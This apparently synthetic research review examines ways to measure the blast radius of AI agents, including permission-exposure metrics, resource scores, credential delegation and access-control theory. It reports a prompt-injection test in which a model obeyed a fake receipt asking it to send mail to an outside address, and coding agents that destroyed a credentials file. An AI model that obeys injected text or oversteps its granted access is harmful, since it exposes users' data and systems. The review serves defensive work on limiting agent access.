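A company can reasonably consider the model's restraint when estimating how often something will go wrong, but restraint shouldn't determine how much access an agent gets. When estimating its worst possible loss, the company should assume that the model will at some point use all the access it has been given.

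### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from ordinary work. Companies would need to count every action their agents took, record what the user had authorised, and report how often an agent tried to go beyond that and whether anything outside the model stopped it. *SudoBench* points out that agent software typically doesn't tell the model who has authorised what. Each of its 135 pairs of scenarios uses the same prompt but reverses the authorisation. A model passes only if it complies in one case and refuses in the other, so a model that refuses everything scores zero.

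Researchers also need to separate obeying a stated limit from inferring an unstated one. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests four products, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, in 500 scenarios where a user makes a harmless request. In one example, three of the four products destroyed an old credentials file. The paper reports that listing what the agent is authorized to do in the prompt changes what the test measures, because the agent then checks its actions against the list instead of inferring the boundary. Users rarely provide such a list, so a test that includes one may make an agent look more careful than it would be in practice.

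A further experiment could show how much restraint adds to an outside control. Suppose the model fails to stop a share m of harmful actions and the control fails to stop a share c. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past both is:

m × c

If the model's restraint fails 10% of the time and the control fails 5% of the time, both would fail together 0.5% of the time, provided their failures are independent. If the same situations defeat both, that figure could be as high as 5%, in which case the model's restraint would add nothing. Researchers could measure this by running the same tasks with restraint alone, the control alone, and both, and letting attackers adapt to each arrangement.

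## How blast radius can be measured

Multiplying those two failure rates gives the chance that a harmful action gets past both the model and the outside control, but not how much damage it then does. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) covers both with a formula borrowed from banking. A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt it would then lose, and the amount outstanding. The equivalent for an agent is:

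expected harm ≈ P × S × B

P is the chance of a harmful action, S is how severe the harm is, and B is the blast radius, meaning the records, accounts, systems or dollars the action can reach.

The banking comparison also suggests how to treat permissions an agent isn't using. Borrowers in trouble tend to draw on credit they had left untouched, so banks count part of the unused limit as exposure. An attacker can similarly put an agent's dormant permissions to work, and the paper adds a "capability conversion factor" to allow for this. P is hard to estimate, because harmful actions are rare and attackers work to make past estimates useless. (The paper also claims that doubling the number of steps between reviews more than doubles P when the risk per step is small. But its formula for P is the same as the earlier one for at least one violation in n actions, and gives slightly less than double.)

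Researchers disagree about what to count when measuring B, though it looks easier because it doesn't require a forecast. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as whatever one mistake or compromise can reach before someone has to make a new authorization decision, which is close to OpenAI's "maximum completed effect". This definition includes network routes, delegated tokens and any service that will act on the agent's behalf. For example, an agent that can't delete a backup itself may still be able to get another service to do it. No published measure covers all of this, and each of the four below focuses on one part.

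### Counting unneeded permissions at each step

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure how long an agent keeps access it doesn't need. They use "capability" for permission to perform one operation on one resource, not for an unforgeable reference like Hardy's. Their main measure, Capability-Step Exposure (CSE), adds up the unneeded permissions at every step of a task:

CSE = Σ |A(t) \ P(t)|, summing over steps t = 1 to T

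A(t) is the set of permissions the agent could use just before step t, P(t) is the set that step needs, and A(t) \ P(t) is what remains of A(t) after taking out P(t). A second measure, Residual Privilege Debt (RPD), counts the permissions still usable after the last step:

RPD = |A(T + 1)|

In the paper's three-step example, an agent reads an object, changes a configuration and sends a message, and each step needs one permission. Under the Static Task Scope policy, the agent has all three permissions throughout. Two are unneeded at each step, so its CSE is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Under Monotonic On-Demand, the agent gets each permission when it first needs it and keeps it, much as MCP clients accumulate scopes, so its CSE is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Under Step Lease, each permission expires at the end of its step, so its CSE is 0.

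Half of Static Task Scope's 6 comes from permissions granted too early and half from permissions kept too long. Yu and colleagues separate the two because granting permissions later fixes only the first problem and making them expire fixes only the second.

The researchers then replayed 12 workflows of their own, which covered storage, communication and cloud operations and had four to seven steps each. They added a Full Access policy, which gives the agent every permission on their list for that kind of work.

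| Policy | CSE in the three-step example | Mean CSE in the replay | Stale part of that mean | Mean RPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Access | Not included | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Static Task Scope | 6 | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Monotonic On-Demand | 3 | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Step Lease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting an agent's grant from Full Access to what the task needs removes most of the exposure, but none of the exposure from stale permissions. A company that reported only the fall in exposure from 117.33 to 26 could give the false impression that its agents were giving up stale permissions.

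The replay provides little evidence about real agents because the mean scores follow from how the researchers built the workflows. Every step needs one permission that no other step needs, so a workflow of T steps always scores T(T − 1) under Static Task Scope and half that under Monotonic On-Demand. The means of 26 and 13 therefore depend only on workflow length. The Full Access figure depends on how many extra permissions the researchers listed. Step Lease scores zero because the test gives it the correct permission for each step, which a working system would have to determine for itself. Yu and colleagues present it as an upper bound on what expiry could achieve.

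The study also included a small test of a real model, Qwen2 7B, on one simulated email task. The model had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 runs, the model received a fake delivery receipt after the approved send, with a request to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to send it all 12 times. The message went out in all nine runs under the policies that let permissions persist, and in none of the three runs under Step Lease. The model completed the required steps in all 24 runs.

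This shows that expiry can stop an attack, but not how often it would. The test used one model, one task and one injected text, and the three repetitions under each policy produced the same sequence of actions. The attack also came just after the sending permission should have expired, which is when expiry helps most. Expiry wouldn't stop an attacker who altered the approved message, because the agent needs permission to send at that moment. Yu and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether this kind of exposure predicts harm.

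Measuring CSE in a company would be harder than in the simulation, where the agent's permissions are exactly those the policy granted. A real agent may also have cached sessions and delegated credentials, and an auditor would have to find them all to know A(t).

### Scoring each resource

CSE counts permission to read a calendar and permission to delete a database as one unit each. Muruaga instead gives each resource a score between 0 and 1, based on how many people and systems it affects (scope), how hard the damage is to undo (irreversibility) and how sensitive the data are. With his default weights:

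blast(r) = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

For one user's calendar entry, he rates these at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1:

0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.14

For a shared team document, the ratings are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6:

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.40

The document gets the higher score under any weights, because its rating is higher on all three factors. Other comparisons depend on the weights. Muruaga scores sending an external email at 0.78 and a customer's personal record at 0.72. Equal weights would reverse the order, giving about 0.73 for the email and 0.77 for the record. Xu found the same kind of reversal between measures of OAuth grants. Nobody has compared the scores with losses, so a score of 0.40 doesn't mean nearly three times as much harm as 0.14.

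Muruaga uses the scores to set a budget for each session. Each action uses up some of the budget, and an agent can reach only resources whose score fits within what is left. Its maximal blast radius is therefore a set of resources rather than a number. For the agent at position i in a delegation chain:

BR(i) = R(i) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β(i) − used(i)}

R(i) is the set of resources in the agent's scope, β(i) is its budget ceiling, and used(i) is how much of the budget the chain has already spent. Muruaga proves that this set can't grow when one agent delegates to the next:

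BR(i) ⊆ BR(i − 1)

The sub-agent can use only resources that its parent could also use. Its scope can contain only resources from its parent's scope. Its remaining budget can't be larger than its parent's, because its ceiling is no higher and everything its parent has already used counts against it.

A sub-agent must inherit the record of how much budget its parent agent has used. Suppose an agent has used so much of its budget that it can no longer reach the production database, which scores 0.88. If its sub-agent started with none of the budget used, it might be able to reach the database. The gateway therefore has to update the total used before each action runs and pass it on at every handover.

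The theorem allows the blast radius to stay the same at every step, so it shrinks only if the company sets it to. Muruaga suggests cutting the ceiling by 30% at each handover. The theorem covers only one chain at a time. If an orchestrating agent divides its work between two sub-agents, each could inherit the same remaining budget, and the theorem doesn't limit how much of it they use in total.

Muruaga concludes that if an attacker takes over a sub-agent, the scope and budget at its position limit the damage. This holds only for the sub-agent's own actions, because it also returns text to its parent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such text can manipulate agents further up the chain, which have more access. Muruaga tested 99 delegation chains of two to eight handovers, and all gave the expected result. This suggests that he implemented the rules correctly, but the tests didn't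 check whether the scores reflect harm.

### Measuring distance across a company

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, measures how far apart an agent's powers are. The idea is that access to two parts of a company that normally have little to do with each other creates more risk than access to two neighbouring ones. Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with divisions under the company, departments under divisions, and so on. The "compositional blast radius" between actions a and b on different resources is:

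d(a, b) = F / 2^(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that reflects how sensitive the resources are.

In the paper's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is one level below the top, so an interest-rate feed in Finance and a software signing key in Engineering have D = 1. With F = 1.75, the distance between them is 1.75 / 8 = 0.21875. Equally sensitive resources would be about 0.055 apart if they were in two different teams within Finance, and 0.875 apart if they were in Compliance and Legal, which share no unit below the whole company.

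Each extra level of separation multiplies the distance by four, while sensitivity can at most double it. So any two resources in different departments of Operations are further apart than any two inside Finance, however sensitive those are. This weighting makes sense if harm mostly comes from crossing departments, but a company could change the scores by redrawing its organisation chart, without changing what any agent can do.

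The distance between two actions on the same resource is always zero. An agent whose only access is to read and delete the production database therefore has a blast radius of zero, the same as the agent in Parisel's example that can only read a compliance bulletin. Parisel acknowledges this gap and leaves it to ordinary access controls and later work on the severity of operations.

The theory measures indirect reach better than counts of permissions, which miss it. Parisel treats one agent as able to influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two communicate directly. In the example, one agent writes to the rate feed and to a queue, both in Finance, and its own actions span a distance of about 0.055. A second agent reads that queue and also has access to the signing key. Including the second agent's actions raises the distance to 0.21875. The same method could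 detect that an invoice assistant can affect payroll through the spreadsheet it edits, as long as someone has recorded that payroll reads that spreadsheet.

The company keeps its map of influence manageable by leaving out anything below a set threshold. In the example, one agent writes release decisions that another reads. Both agents also have access elsewhere, but for this kind of link Parisel compares only what the first can write with what the second can read. All of that is in one part of Finance, so the distance is only about 0.014 and the map omits the link in that direction. Parisel treats connections on the map as reasons for a review, not evidence that harm has occurred, and tests the theory only on this invented company.

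### Following stolen credentials

Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, bring in the chance that something goes wrong. They work for OP Pohjola, a Finnish financial group, and their model covers networked services in general, not AI agents in particular. It maps which services can issue or derive credentials for others, so that a thief who takes over one service can also enter those below it. The blast-radius score is:

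score = Σ p(x) × W(x), summing over every service and issuer x

p(x) is the chance that an attacker compromises x during some period, and W(x) is the total weight, or importance, of the services the attacker could then enter, including x itself if it is a service.

The paper's example has six services of equal weight, a to f, in two separate groups. Service b, which has a 2% chance of compromise, issues credentials to c. Service e, with a 1% chance, issues them to f. Nothing else is at risk, so the score is:

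0.02 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.06

If the central issuer in each group gave c and f their credentials directly, a thief who took over b or e would get only that service, and the score would fall to 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. The services would still communicate the same way, so this change would add no delay between the groups.

The score can count a service twice if an attacker could reach it from two places, so it is an upper bound on the expected loss. The bound is close to the expected loss when the chances are small and independent. The score needs an extra term when services in different groups accept credentials from the same issuer, because an attacker who controls that issuer can bypass the boundary between the groups.

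Taipale and Lainio applied the method to recorded calls among 32 services. Dividing the services into as many as six groups reduced the expected impact by up to 36% compared with a single group. But they invented the risks and weights, so the result shows what the method could do for a company with good estimates. They say the model doesn't estimate the chance of compromise.

This approach fits the Drift thefts well. Drift's token store would be one x with a very large W, since it gave access to hundreds of companies' accounts. The approach fits a forged invoice poorly, because the assistant pays with its own credential and no stolen credential gives access to another service.

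### Whether anyone can determine what an agent can reach

All these measures require knowing what an agent can reach, now or after other programs have passed it more access. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no general method can answer a basic version of this question. They represent a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has to that object. Commands check the table for certain rights and then change it. In their example, Sam creates a file called Data and, as its owner, gives Joe the right to read it.

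A right "leaks" if some series of commands would put it in a cell where it wasn't before. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every starting table and set of commands, whether a given right can leak. The proof uses the table to imitate a computer. For any computer program, one can write commands that follow it step by step and leak the right only if the program stops. A perfect test for leaks would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do that.

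The question is undecidable even when commands can only add to the table, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and corrected two errors in other parts of the 1976 paper, but the main result stands.

Despite this result, people can still analyse particular systems. Tripunitara and Li describe one in which a user called alice owns a file but nobody has the right to read anything. Only someone who already has the read right can use the one command that grants it, so that right can never leak. The right to own a file leaks as soon as alice creates a new one. That is harmless, so a leak in this technical sense isn't always a security problem.

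Restricting the commands can make the question easy. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, contrasts the 1976 result with a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described in the same year, now called the take-grant model. It draws users and objects as points, with labelled arrows for rights, and has only four rules:

- **Take.** If A has the "take" right over B, A can acquire any right B has.
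- **Grant.** If A has the "grant" right over B, A can give B any right A has.
- **Create.** A can create a new object and have rights over it.
- **Remove.** A can give up rights it has.

Because the rules are fixed, an algorithm can tell whether a right could ever spread from one point to another by looking for certain kinds of path. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

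The model describes some agent incidents well. Anyone who can read a file containing a token can use the token's rights, which is much like having a "take" right over the token. A map that included such files would have shown a short path from PocketOS's agent to the production volume, but nobody had noticed the token was there.

A company's mailbox, drive and payment service each have their own rules for sharing and approval, which are more varied than take and grant. The 1976 undecidability result rules out only a method that works for every system, so it may still be possible to analyse these three. If the accounts and files were fixed, a program could in principle check every possible state of the permissions table. But people and agents keep creating files, links and tokens, vendors change their rules, and no single administrator can see all the grants. Missing information is therefore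 likely to be a problem well before undecidability is.

Analysts can deal with some of this by assuming the worst, as in Miller and Shapiro's looser bound on authority. If they still find no path from the agent to the bank account, the company can rely on that answer, provided the map is complete. A table of rights isn't complete, because it leaves out people who act on an agent's emails.

Shi and colleagues' survey of agent security extends the argument to agents themselves. It describes an agent instructed to simulate some program and carry out a forbidden deletion only if the program stops. No checker can always determine beforehand whether such an agent will attempt the deletion. The survey concludes that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance, but this doesn't follow. The proof is about predicting what the agent will try, and a company doesn't need that prediction if its cloud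 host refuses every deletion. The proof also assumes the agent might run forever, whereas a company can stop its agents after an hour. An upper limit on the harm depends on what the surrounding systems allow, which is often easier to establish than what a model will do.

### Permission counts and actual losses

The four measures need different information from the company, and each leaves out some kinds of harm altogether.

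| Measure | What someone has to supply | A harm it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' CSE | The permissions each step really needs | Payment of a forged invoice at the step that pays invoices |
| Muruaga's score | Three ratings for each resource, the weights and a budget | Payment of the wrong amount from an account the agent may use |
| Parisel's distance | A tree of the company's resources, sensitivity labels and a threshold | An outage, since the labels cover only confidentiality and integrity |
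| Taipale and Lainio's score | A chance of compromise and a weight for every service | A break-in through a software flaw |

A company can count an agent's permissions before the agent has run, using the vendors' published tables, and two auditors should get the same answer. The counts are useful for comparing two versions of the same agent's grant, especially when one includes every permission in the other. They are much less useful for comparing different agents, because an agent with a single permission to pay any supplier any amount could do more damage than one with fifty permissions to read public calendars.

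Measures of harm use the right units but need information that companies rarely have. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes calculating several from an agent's logs. Its unsafe action rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a policy. Like an attack success rate, it counts a misplaced calendar entry and an emptied bank account equally. The paper also defines an expected monetary loss over a fixed period under attack. But the costs it lists are for API calls, computing, storage and data transfer, so this metric measures the bill an attacker could run up more directly than the money or records an attacker could steal.

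For now, a company probably learns more from estimating each of its worst losses in ordinary units than from combining them into one score. It could estimate the most money an agent can pay out before someone intervenes, how many customer records the agent can copy, and how long a service would be down if the agent deleted it. These figures can't be added together, but a manager can decide whether each is acceptable without having to decide how many leaked records are as bad as a day's outage.

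To find out which measure best predicts losses, researchers would need data on losses matched to the grants that agents held at the time. For each agent, they would need to know its permissions, any other credentials it could find, the controls in force, how much work it did and what harm followed. They would also need data on agents that caused no harm, which incident reports leave out. They could then compute each measure from the grants and test how well it predicted the losses. If CSE did no better than a count of permissions, for example, recording an agent's access at every step wouldn't be worth the effort.

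The public accounts of the Drift and Klue thefts report the number of affected organisations and stolen records, but they don't compare the access each customer had granted with its losses. Salesforce could see which tokens the attackers used and what they exported, but only the customers knew how much harm the theft caused them.

Even matched data could mislead, because companies tend to give broad access to agents that do important work. Those agents would be involved in larger losses even if the extra permissions made no difference. Researchers could run a fairer test by taking many similar agents, narrowing the permissions of a randomly chosen half, and comparing the results. But serious losses are rare, and a few very large ones could dominate the average, so the test might take years. By then, both the agents and the attacks would have changed. Counting the harmful actions that outside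 controls blocked would give results sooner, but researchers would still have to show that agents with more blocked actions later cause larger losses.
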